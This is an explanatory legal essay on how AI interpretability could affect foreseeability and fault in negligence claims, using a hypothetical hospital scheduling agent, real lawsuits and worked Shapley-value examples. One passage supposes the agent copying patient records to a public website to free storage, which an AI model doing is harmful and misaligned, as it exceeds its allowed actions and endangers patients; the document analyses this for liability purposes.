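# How interpretability could change foreseeability and fault in AI harm cases

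## Negligence law and the black-box problem

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It applies to companies that build or use artificial intelligence just as it does to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. The duty of care needs no contract, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. However, a claim will typically fail if the harm was unforeseeable, meaning that no reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

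AI makes this rule harder to apply. A modern AI product is built around a model, a large mathematical system that has learned from data, and even the engineers who trained it often cannot say how or why it produced a particular output. This opacity is why engineers and lawyers call such models black boxes. A defendant can raise an opacity defence, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm because nobody could see how the model worked. Scholars disagree about whether courts should accept this defence. Researchers in a field called interpretability have begun to work out what happens inside such models, and their results could undermine the defence's factual premise.

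### The hospital's scheduling agent

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) begins with a hospital that uses an autonomous AI agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. Such agents carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The agent wrongly gives a critical cardiac patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Suppose two further facts that Abungu does not include: the patient's file recorded missed appointments, and an analysis of the model after the death suggests that the model relied on them when it assigned the low priority.

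The developer is the company that trained the model and built the agent. The deployer is the hospital, which put the agent to use. The claimant (plaintiff in American usage) is the patient's family, who could sue either or both. The analysis is only evidence at this point. It may be wrong, and it did not exist when the agent drew up the list.

### What the family must prove

In *A.W. v. Lancaster County School District* (2010), the Nebraska Supreme Court lists the usual American elements of negligence as a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damages. Many lawyers count five elements because they treat the two parts of causation separately.

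Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards the claimant. Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, which is what fault means in negligence. Factual causation is normally decided by a but-for test, which is met if the patient would have lived had the developer or the hospital acted with proper care. Proximate cause limits liability so that a careless defendant does not pay for every remote or freakish consequence. In the hospital case, the damage is the patient's death.

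The family has to establish every element of negligence. *Purging Foreseeability* (Cardi, 2005) stresses that duty and breach are independent of each other. A defendant who behaved unreasonably but owed no duty escapes liability, and so does one who owed a duty and fulfilled it. The family must therefore show more than that an AI system's error led to the death. They must identify something that a reasonable developer or hospital would have done differently.

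Foreseeability matters morally as well as practically. Owen (2009) argues in *Figuring Foreseeability* that blame presupposes a choice, and that a choice presupposes some ability to understand where it might lead. If an actor could not have conceived that an action might cause a certain kind of harm, it makes little sense to call the action a wrong against the person who suffered it. This idea gives the opacity defence its appeal. Owen also concedes that foreseeability gives judges very little guidance, repeating the old complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing."

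### Foreseeability at breach, proximate cause and duty

Foreseeability is vague partly because American courts ask about it at three separate points in the same case. Who answers the question and how much detail the defendant must have been able to foresee both change from one point to the next.

To decide breach, the jury considers what injuries a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have thought might follow from the conduct, how likely they were and how serious. It does not ask whether that person would have predicted the exact injury. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount, drive home separately and pass out at the wheel. One flattens a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. The damages they owe will differ enormously, but they are equally negligent because each created the same range of risks.

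The jury must also judge the risk as it stood at the time. In the Nebraska case, a stranger walked into an elementary school and sexually assaulted a five-year-old in a restroom. The issue for the court was what the school's employees knew, when they knew it, and whether a reasonable person would have inferred a danger from those facts. The same inquiry suits the hospital case, where what an analyst learned about the model after the death counts towards breach only if it shows what the developer or the hospital knew, or should have known, beforehand.

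How much care a foreseeable risk demands depends on its size and on the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour, while the attendant who might have raised the alarm had been ashore for some 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent when

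B < P × L.

Lawyers call this the Hand formula. The court used no figures, and few courts since have had reliable ones. For a neural network, the hardest term to estimate may be the burden of precautions. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes this burden as largely undefined, because neither developers nor hospitals have a settled list of the precautions that reasonable care includes.

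Proximate cause has a narrower focus, the injury the claimant actually suffered. According to Cardi, a claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the manner in which it happened was unforeseeable, or the defendant could not have foreseen harm to this claimant. The standard illustration is *The Wagon Mound*, a Sydney case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1961. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil escape into the harbour. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the docks, so the crew were in breach. But a welder's spark set fire to floating cotton, which ignited the oil, and the plaintiff's dock burned. The judges accepted that a fire on the water was not foreseeable, so the defendant did not have to pay for the fire damage.

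Courts disagree most about duty, the element that the judge decides. Some judges reason in broad categories. In *Tarasoff*, California's Supreme Court held that psychologists as a class owe a duty to people whom their patients threaten, partly because psychologists are well placed to foresee the danger. Other judges look closely at the facts of the particular case, so their inquiry overlaps heavily with the questions left to the jury. The division goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway employees jostled a passenger, whose package of fireworks fell and exploded, and the blast toppled scales onto Helen Palsgraf at the far end of the platform. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed Palsgraf no duty because it could not have foreseen harm to someone standing there. Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large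 and that the distance between act and injury was a matter of proximate cause.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* rejects the use of foreseeability in deciding duty. The Institute is a body of judges, scholars and practitioners whose summaries of the law are influential but do not bind courts. According to Steenson (2023), the Restatement makes foreseeability part of breach and leaves it to the jury. It also drops the term "proximate cause" and uses a test of whether the harm was of the same general type that made the conduct wrongful. Nebraska, Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from duty. Abungu reports that most states have not, and that many still treat it as the most important factor in deciding duty. Owen defends their approach, arguing that foreseeability has a proper gatekeeping role at the start of a negligence case.

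The choice affects how far the family's case gets, because a judge who finds the death unforeseeable at the duty stage can dismiss the claim before a jury hears any evidence about the model. The trial judge in the Nebraska case ended the claim in much this way, but the state's Supreme Court sent it back because reasonable people could disagree about foreseeability. Cardi nonetheless expected the Restatement to change results only in marginal cases, since a judge can still decide breach when no reasonable jury could find it. This division between judge and jury rarely arises in England, where judges almost always try negligence claims without a jury.

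In an American court the hospital case would produce roughly these questions:

| Element | Who decides | What the decider would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Do developers of scheduling agents, and hospitals that use them, owe care to the patients on the list? In most states: could they foresee harm to such patients? |
| Breach | Jury | Would a reasonable developer or hospital have foreseen that the agent might rank urgent patients too low, and done more to prevent it? |
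| Proximate cause | Jury | Was a death from delayed surgery, brought about in this way, the kind of harm that made the conduct careless? |

Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular chain of events. The family would say that a scheduling agent can obviously misjudge urgency. The developer would reply that nobody could have predicted that a model would count missed appointments against someone who needed heart surgery. The model's inner workings scarcely matter to foreseeability if the court accepts the family's description, but they matter a great deal if it accepts the developer's. In that case, evidence that an engineer could have found the model's reliance on missed appointments in advance would seriously damage the defence.

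### How product liability differs

The family might also bring a product liability claim, which concerns the condition of the product rather than the conduct of those who made or sold it. In European Union law the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove fault. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) describe a defective product as one that lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mixture, varying by state, of strict standards, under which a careful producer may still have to pay, and standards that resemble negligence. They also found in 2024 that courts, in the few cases on the issue, mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it formed part of a physical one. Abungu (2026) sees courts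 becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products. Negligence remains available alongside product liability, and is the more natural claim against the hospital, which did not make or sell the agent and whose possible fault lies in how it used the agent.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

Conventional software consists of instructions that one programmer writes and another can read. If the hospital had bought such a program, an expert could search the code for a rule about missed appointments. A neural network, the kind of model that underlies current AI agents, contains no such list of rules. Its developer chooses a mathematical structure with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a large body of data. Htin describes the system's logic as induced rather than written.

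People can therefore inspect every number in the machine without being able to follow its reasoning. A language model, for example, turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers before it produces words again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these intermediate numbers activations and acknowledges that people cannot easily decode them. One obstacle is that a concept need not correspond to a single neuron, the basic computing unit of the network. Abungu notes that individual neurons in large models tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once. Neurons may still be more useful for explaining a model than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons describe a language model's computation as compactly as the specialised tools that researchers had built to replace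 them.

Training also does not specifically steer the network toward causes rather than coincidences. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute the success of such systems mainly to their ability to find correlations in very large datasets. If patients who missed appointments tended to be placed lower on surgical lists in the hospital's old records, a model could learn that association and apply it to someone whose heart was failing. No engineer would have chosen that rule, and the engineers might not have noticed it. Htin suggests a comparison with mechanical accidents, in which an expert can examine a sheared bolt, reconstruct the failure and say what a competent professional should have anticipated.

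### Secrecy, expertise and technical opacity

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that an owner creates on purpose, opacity that results from a lack of expert knowledge, and opacity intrinsic to the system. People often confuse these three kinds, which call for different remedies in a lawsuit.

All three difficulties could be present in the hospital case. The developer may guard the model's parameters and training data as trade secrets. The family and most of the hospital's staff would not understand that material if they had it. And the developer's own engineers, with full access and years of training, may still be unable to explain why the model ranked this patient so low. Interpretability research can remove only this last difficulty, technical opacity. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, and with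 a lack of expertise by hearing an expert witness.

A developer that raises the opacity defence has to rely on technical opacity, because it cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by what it has itself concealed. A hospital, by contrast, may have been unable to see inside the agent simply because the developer would not let it. The family could still face difficulties after the technical problem is solved, because techniques for examining a model's internal workings generally need access to its parameters, which the developer controls.

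### Interpretability and the questions it raises

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of its inputs, internal workings or training data. Attribution methods score how much each input, internal part or training example contributed to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to identify the internal parts of a network that cause a behaviour, then test the finding by changing those parts. Abungu reports that they have done this for small networks and simple tasks, and have made some progress on larger networks.

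Behavioural testing, unlike interpretability, examines only a model's outputs. The developer could have run a thousand invented patients through the scheduling agent, varying only the number of missed appointments, and checked whether their places on the list changed. The availability of that test would weaken a claim that the harm was unforeseeable, whatever the state of interpretability research. Interpretability matters most for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for and for explaining a single decision after the event.

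Suppose the family's lawyers present the analysis of the missed appointments in court. Can the developer still argue that the harm was unforeseeable if a method existed that might have exposed the model's reliance on the record before the patient died? Did the hospital also have to look for such faults, or insist that the developer do so? Must a family with no access to the model now produce such an explanation to win? How far should a judge or jury trust the explanation, given that it can sound convincing without matching what the model computed?

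## Whether opacity excuses a defendant

The developer of the hospital's scheduling agent would probably admit that the agent made a mistake and fall back on the opacity defence. Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) set out an influential version of the reasoning behind that defence. In Abungu's summary, AI models find hidden patterns in enormous datasets, arrive at solutions people would not think of, act faster than anyone can follow and rely on relationships too complex to picture. Bathaee asks how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. On this reasoning, the harm at the hospital looks unforeseeable.

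Matthew Scherer had taken a similar view in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). One of his examples was C-Path, a program that learned to assess breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour revealed more about a patient's prospects than doctors had assumed. He suggested that a court might even treat what a system learns after it leaves its designers as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of responsibility.

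Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland (2020) extend the argument to precautions. In Abungu's account, they reason that if nobody can list the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough. A diligent developer may therefore not be at fault when its system misbehaves. Even if someone was careless with the system, its unforeseeable behaviour may break the causal link between that carelessness and the injury.

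These writers mostly pointed to a gap in the law. Bathaee proposed relaxing the tests for intent and causation where a system is opaque or runs without supervision, which would help claimants. But a defendant can argue that the gap exists without accepting Bathaee's proposal for closing it.

### Predicting a model without explaining it

A developer can predict that a model will fail without being able to explain why, but the argument from opacity treats these as the same ability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they learned much earlier that it could damage the stomach. A developer can likewise measure how often its scheduling agent puts urgent patients in the wrong place in the queue without knowing why. If the rate is one in five hundred and the hospital schedules thousands of operations a year, the developer can foresee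 that some patient will suffer, though it cannot predict which one.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words such as "autonomous", "unpredictable" and "unexplainable" wrongly suggest that human control has vanished. People still supply the data, choose the mathematical function that training optimises and decide where to use the result. Kim adds that the relationship between a model's inputs and its outputs is known and deterministic. The misleading vocabulary could lead legislators to underestimate how far liability rules can prevent harm, and could lead courts to fail to trace a harmful output to the human conduct behind it.

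Determinism alone does not make a model's output foreseeable. An engineer can know every step of a calculation and still not know the answer until a computer runs it, and many language models also produce output that is partly random. But a fixed relationship between inputs and outputs does let a developer learn from experiments. A pattern that appears in testing will probably appear again in use, so a developer that tests widely can foresee a good deal.

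The defence has a stronger argument when the fault is rare. The scheduling model might count missed appointments heavily only when the patient has also changed address and been referred by an outside clinic. A thousand test cases might contain no such patient. The developer could then argue with some justification that ordinary testing had given it no warning, and the family would need to show that another kind of inspection would have given one.

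Bathaee's inference from what the builders could foresee to what a reasonable person could foresee also depends on how hard the builders looked. The reasonable person here is another developer with the relevant expertise. If competent engineers made a serious effort and still could not foresee a fault, a hypothetical colleague probably could not have done better. But a developer that never tried its agent on urgent cases cannot use its own surprise as proof that the fault was unforeseeable. The law may treat it as having constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that a reasonable inquiry would have produced.

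A claimant might go further and argue that unpredictability is itself a warning, because a company that releases an agent knowing it will sometimes behave in unexpected ways has foreseen that much. But this would make almost any release of a modern AI system careless, whatever the developer had done to make it safe. A Georgia court rejected a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

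Harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the agent's output. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, and they often don't require the claimant to show that the defendant could have foreseen how it would happen.

The House of Lords applied this rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were exploring it, a lamp fell into the hole and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of them, aged eight. The judges held the defendant liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

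A year later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) the other way. A factory worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of extremely hot molten liquid. After a minute or two the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Experiments after the accident showed that the heat had changed the cover chemically, releasing water that turned to steam. Nobody in the industry had suspected this could happen. The claimant's lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable, and that a burn from an eruption was only a variation on a burn from a splash. The judges disagreed, and the claim failed.

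The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Each claimant suffered burns, and each defendant could have foreseen burns from the source that caused them. In *Doughty* the court in effect treated the mechanism of injury as part of the kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound* the Privy Council distinguished damage by fouling from damage by fire, and that decision leaves courts the same freedom to choose how to describe the harm.

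In the hospital case, the family would rely on *Hughes*. Delayed treatment is the most obvious risk when a machine decides the order of operations, and the model's reliance on missed appointments is only how the delay came about. The developer would prefer *Doughty*, and could compare that reliance to the hidden chemistry of the cover, since in both cases experts discovered the cause only by experimenting afterwards. The comparison is weak because the factory had no reason to suspect its cover was dangerous, whereas AI developers know that models pick up stray correlations from their training data.

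Two scholars of AI liability take the broader view of foreseeability. According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch argues that a court can hold a developer or user liable as long as the category of harm was foreseeable, and that AI's unpredictability calls for targeted refinements of tort law rather than an overhaul. On proximate cause, Gabriel Weil would have courts ask whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. He accepts that some failures are much harder to foresee than others, including misuse by malicious people and complicated cases of a system pursuing the wrong goal.

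Their approach would defeat the opacity defence in most cases where a product fails at its own job. It helps less when the harm has little to do with that job. For example, the scheduling agent might try to free up storage by copying patient records to a public website, where a violent former partner uses them to find someone. A developer might have considered every way of misranking a patient and never thought of this. The injury would be of a different kind from the one that made scheduling risky, and the developer's inability to see how the agent chose its actions would be a stronger excuse.

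### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu objects for a different reason, arguing that developers chose the model's opacity and so should not benefit from it, even if it did make the harm hard to foresee.

*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar, discusses abstraction, the engineering habit of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. An engineer might describe a coffee machine as taking in water and beans and producing coffee, and leave the source of the beans to someone else. The paper points out that drawing this boundary also involves a claim about who is responsible for what lies outside it.

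Abungu applies this to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Developers adopt it because it performs well, and so define their task as finding whatever mathematical relationship gives the most accurate output. In exchange, they give up the ability to follow the reasoning. They make a similar trade-off when they give a system autonomy. In reinforcement learning, for instance, developers specify a reward but not how to earn it, so they know in advance that they have not specified what the model will do in every situation.

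One reply is that no choice of abstraction is to blame, because opacity comes from the nature of large AI systems and the limits of what any designer can know. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because more reflective design could make models considerably less opaque, and developers who ignore known risks are still making a choice. How much less opaque is an empirical question, and a measured example would strengthen the argument.

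Developers could also point to the money they spend on interpretability research. Abungu sees this spending as mostly a reaction to problems the companies created by putting performance first. That may be true of the industry's history, but it does not settle whether a particular company took reasonable care with a particular product. A developer also cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors build models the same way, because American courts have long held that an entire industry's custom can be careless. Abungu cites *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York case about a landlord's glass shower door.

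The resulting proposal is narrower than the argument for it, covering only claims against developers for personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. Under it, courts would keep existing rules where those already suit claimants. When deciding duty, they would stop asking whether the particular accident was foreseeable and instead recognise a general category. Juries would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause.

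The change would matter most in states such as New York, where Abungu says judges look closely at the circumstances before recognising a duty. The hospital's developer could argue that the low priority arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who agreed could end the case at summary judgment, without a trial. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether someone had suffered personal injury because the agent was misused, malfunctioned or was misaligned, meaning that it behaved in a way that conflicted with what people intended. The family would easily pass that test. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons. Under the proposal, judges there could do so only for a reason as exceptional as national security. Oregon's courts would not have to change anything, because they already in effect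 presume foreseeability at this stage.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have criticised removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that the prospect of liability might encourage developers to choose more transparent designs.

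Under the first half of that answer, much of the opacity defence would survive. The developer would lose the chance to have the case thrown out early, but it could still tell the jury that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. If choosing an opaque design disqualifies a developer from relying on opacity, it is not obvious why the developer should still be able to rely on it before a jury. Abungu accepts that the argument also bears on proximate cause, but focuses on duty because claimants face the greatest obstacles there.

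### Whether developers had a readable alternative

The design-choice argument holds only if a less opaque alternative was available. Abungu lists simple decision trees, rule-based systems, small neural networks and models that borrow part of the transformer's design, but acknowledges that they are often less accurate or harder to scale. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether the patient has chest pain and whether a scan is abnormal, and anyone can trace the path from the answers to the result.

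Transparent models cannot do the work that language models do. A decision tree, for example, cannot read a referral letter, negotiate a slot with the anaesthetics department and rewrite the afternoon's list when a surgeon falls ill. A developer that wanted to sell an agent with those abilities had no transparent architecture to build it on, so it could sell an opaque product or none at all. A court would be unlikely to find the developer negligent for selling an opaque product, because the same reasoning would make the whole industry negligent.

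The family could make a more modest case, that only some of the agent's jobs required a language model. The developer could have let the model read letters and send messages while a short set of published rules ranked the patients. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Abungu cites, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. If clinical urgency depends mainly on a few recorded facts, the developer would have given up little by using a readable ranking component, and anyone reading its rules could have seen whether missed appointments counted. The model could still have misread a letter and passed on the wrong facts, but a doctor could have spotted that error more easily.

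Interpretability research might supply an alternative where no such division is possible. A developer that can examine a transformer's internals can keep using the transformer, with all its abilities, and decide whether to inspect it before release. Inspection is then another precaution to weigh, and lower inspection costs reduce the burden of precaution (B) in the Hand formula.

For now, developers can realistically choose to inspect their models for only some faults. This developer had that choice if a method that existed before the patient died had a fair chance of exposing the model's reliance on missed appointments, at a price a reasonable developer would have paid. If the only successful examples involved small networks and simple tasks, the family would be criticising the developer for not using a tool that did not yet work. Better tools will sometimes help defendants, because a developer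 that had inspected its model thoroughly and found nothing wrong would have better evidence of care than it could have offered when nobody was able to look.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Judges have had few chances to consider any of this. The closest decision so far came after Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a false statement generated by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, and in the summary he was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

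In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also held that Walters had no damages to recover and found no evidence of fault. Walters had argued that a prudent company would not release a system that generates falsehoods about people. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable simply for operating ChatGPT, which would be strict liability. Walters needed to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not rebut expert evidence that OpenAI had worked harder than its competitors to reduce errors.

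Walters lost on fault because he failed to identify a better precaution, not because the error was unforeseeable. OpenAI knew that its model made things up and told its users so. Opacity can make it harder for a plaintiff to identify a better precaution, since it is difficult to say how a developer should have corrected a mechanism that nobody understands. The decision comes from a single trial court and concerns defamation, where the law protects speech in ways that would not help the developer of a hospital agent, but its reasoning about fault could also apply outside defamation.

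### The Florida State University suits

A much more serious case is before a federal court in Florida. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the accused, a student, had talked to ChatGPT for months, uploaded photographs of his guns and received advice on how to use them. It also alleges that those conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to hurt people.

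OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesman quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

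This sounds like the opacity defence, but OpenAI says that it did not know what a user was thinking. How ChatGPT works inside has little bearing on that, because the alleged warning signs were in ordinary English in the conversations. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have had people or software watching for them. Interpretability might matter to one detail, Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Analysing the model's internal workings might help to show which is true, and that could affect what a careful developer ought to have fixed.

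Others have also sued. The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), filed in July, alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could produce dangerous outputs. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported another suit, by survivor Reese Gourley, in August. These claimants describe the risk in general terms, as they have reason to do under *Hughes*, while OpenAI focuses on the particular crime.

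The court has not yet decided who is right. Joshi has argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI then asked for the dismissal of three suits over the shooting. It argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Florida's attorney general wants legislation that would make companies pay heavy fines and pay victims when their chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

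### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Scherer's suggestion that a system's own learning might count as a superseding cause would now be very hard to defend in a California court.

The statute still allows the opacity defence, because it expressly leaves defendants free to present evidence on causation and foreseeability, to raise other defences and to argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The hospital's developer could not tell a Californian jury that it is not responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. A skilled lawyer will usually be able to turn the forbidden argument into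 the permitted one, but will then need evidence about what developers could have known, not just a description of the technology.

### The English view

English courts have yet to decide these questions, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a non-binding statement of how it thinks they would. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarises the statement. The Taskforce recognises that AI's reasoning is opaque and its outputs can be unpredictable, but concludes that these difficulties are no greater than those earlier technologies posed, and that judges can extend existing law by analogy.

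A developer's chance of avoiding liability would depend heavily on how specialised its product was. The Taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists to read scans. Its developer may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A company that makes a general-purpose model is in a stronger position, because the model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the harmful one was foreseeable. The Taskforce thinks that a duty is unlikely where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

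That last conclusion follows from the breadth of the model's uses, not from the difficulty of reading its internal workings. Even perfect interpretability would not let a developer predict that a customer would build a surgical scheduler. But it might reveal that the model tends to rely on irrelevant details in a person's record. That tendency could do damage in many products, so the developer would then find it harder to blame the harm on an unexpected use.

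The hospital could be worse off in England than in America. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. This is because a hospital's duty to protect its patients can be non-delegable, meaning it remains responsible for work it entrusts to someone else. If the same rule covered scheduling, the trust's inability to see inside the agent would not excuse it. It would have to pay the family and then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

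### Where opacity still helps a defendant

Opacity is a weak defence to the hospital family's claim if the court accepts delayed surgery as the relevant kind of harm. The defence is stronger in an American state where the judge considers the precise accident before recognising a duty and can dismiss the claim early. Abungu's proposal would prevent dismissal on that ground, but no court has adopted it.

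Before a jury, the opacity defence is most useful for contesting breach. The developer can concede that it expected the model to rank some patients wrongly and still ask what it should have done about this one. If testing would have caught the fault, or a readable set of rules could have replaced the model's ranking, the family can name a precaution the developer should have taken. If the fault was rare and hidden in a model whose abilities the hospital needed, the family may be, like Walters, certain that something went wrong but unable to name the precaution that would have prevented it. Opacity can also prevent the family from proving that the missed appointments caused the low ranking.

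An interpretability method could be the missing precaution, but only if a reasonable developer could have used it before the patient died and would probably have found the fault by doing so.

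## What interpretability methods reveal about a model

Interpretability methods differ in what they measure and what access they need, and both affect whether any of them could have exposed the scheduling agent's reliance on missed appointments. Some methods require only permission to run the model. Others require its parameters, and one family requires the training data as well.

Interpretability methods also differ in whether they explain a single output or describe a general tendency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes why a model made a particular decision from how it handles a whole class of problems. A negligence claim usually needs answers to both questions. To prove causation, the family must explain why the agent gave one patient a low priority on one day. Breach usually depends on whether the agent tends to give lower priority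 to people who miss appointments, because a developer chooses its precautions before it knows who the patients will be. Neither answer guarantees the other. For example, an agent that routinely penalises missed appointments might have ranked this patient low because it misread the date of a scan.

### Scoring the contents of a file

Suppose the agent gives each patient a priority score out of 100, and the dead patient's file recorded missed appointments and a transfer from another clinic. An analyst runs the model on four versions of the file. The score is 80 with neither entry, 50 with only the missed appointments, 70 with only the transfer, and 20 with both, as in the real file. Together the two entries lowered the score by 60 points, and the analyst wants to know how much of that drop to attribute to each.

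A common way to divide the score among the entries in a file is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its participants. The analyst adds the entries one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each entry.

| Order of adding the entries | Effect of missed appointments | Effect of transfer |
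|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments first | 50 − 80 = −30 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Transfer first | 20 − 70 = −50 | 70 − 80 = −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −40 | −20 |

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives the general formula. If there are m factors, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in a set S are present, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

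where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors it is always one half, which gives the simple averages in the table.

The two values add up to −60, the full drop from 80 to 20. The missed appointments alone cause a drop of 30 points and the transfer alone causes a drop of 10, so the combination lowers the result by 20 points more than the separate effects added together. The Shapley value splits that extra drop equally between the two entries, which hides the fact that it occurs only when both are present. A developer who had tested each entry separately would have seen only the 30-point and 10-point drops.

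Deleting the missed appointments from the real file raises the score from 20 to 70. That 50-point gain is closer to what a court considering causation would want to know than the −40, which does not show what would have happened without the missed appointments. The court would still need the other patients' scores to work out whether a 70 would have secured an earlier operation.

An analyst must also decide what it means for a factor to be absent. This example compares the patient with an otherwise identical one who never missed an appointment or changed clinics. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this approach Baseline Shapley. Another approach averages the model's scores over all the records that share the factors under consideration. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different versions can produce very different values for the same decision,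 so an expert witness who reports a Shapley value should say which version it is and who the comparison patient was.

The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, and twenty factors produce more than a million, so analysts usually sample some of the possible orders. For a network that reads free text, they can use a related technique called integrated gradients. They move the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real file, measure at each step how sensitive the score is to each part of the input, and add up the results.

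Unlike integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internal calculations, Baseline Shapley needs only the outputs. It is a systematic form of behavioural testing, so the developer could have used it before release, and the family's expert could use it afterwards, needing only permission to run the agent. But someone must first think to vary missed appointments, and the result doesn't show how the agent got from the file to the score.

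### Looking for concepts in the activations

Researchers who want to know what happens in between can start with the network's activations. One tool is a probe, a simple statistical model that tries to predict some fact from these intermediate numbers. In the hospital case, an analyst would run several thousand patient files through the agent, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to identify which patients had missed appointments. If the probe then succeeded on files that weren't used to train it, the activations must contain that information.

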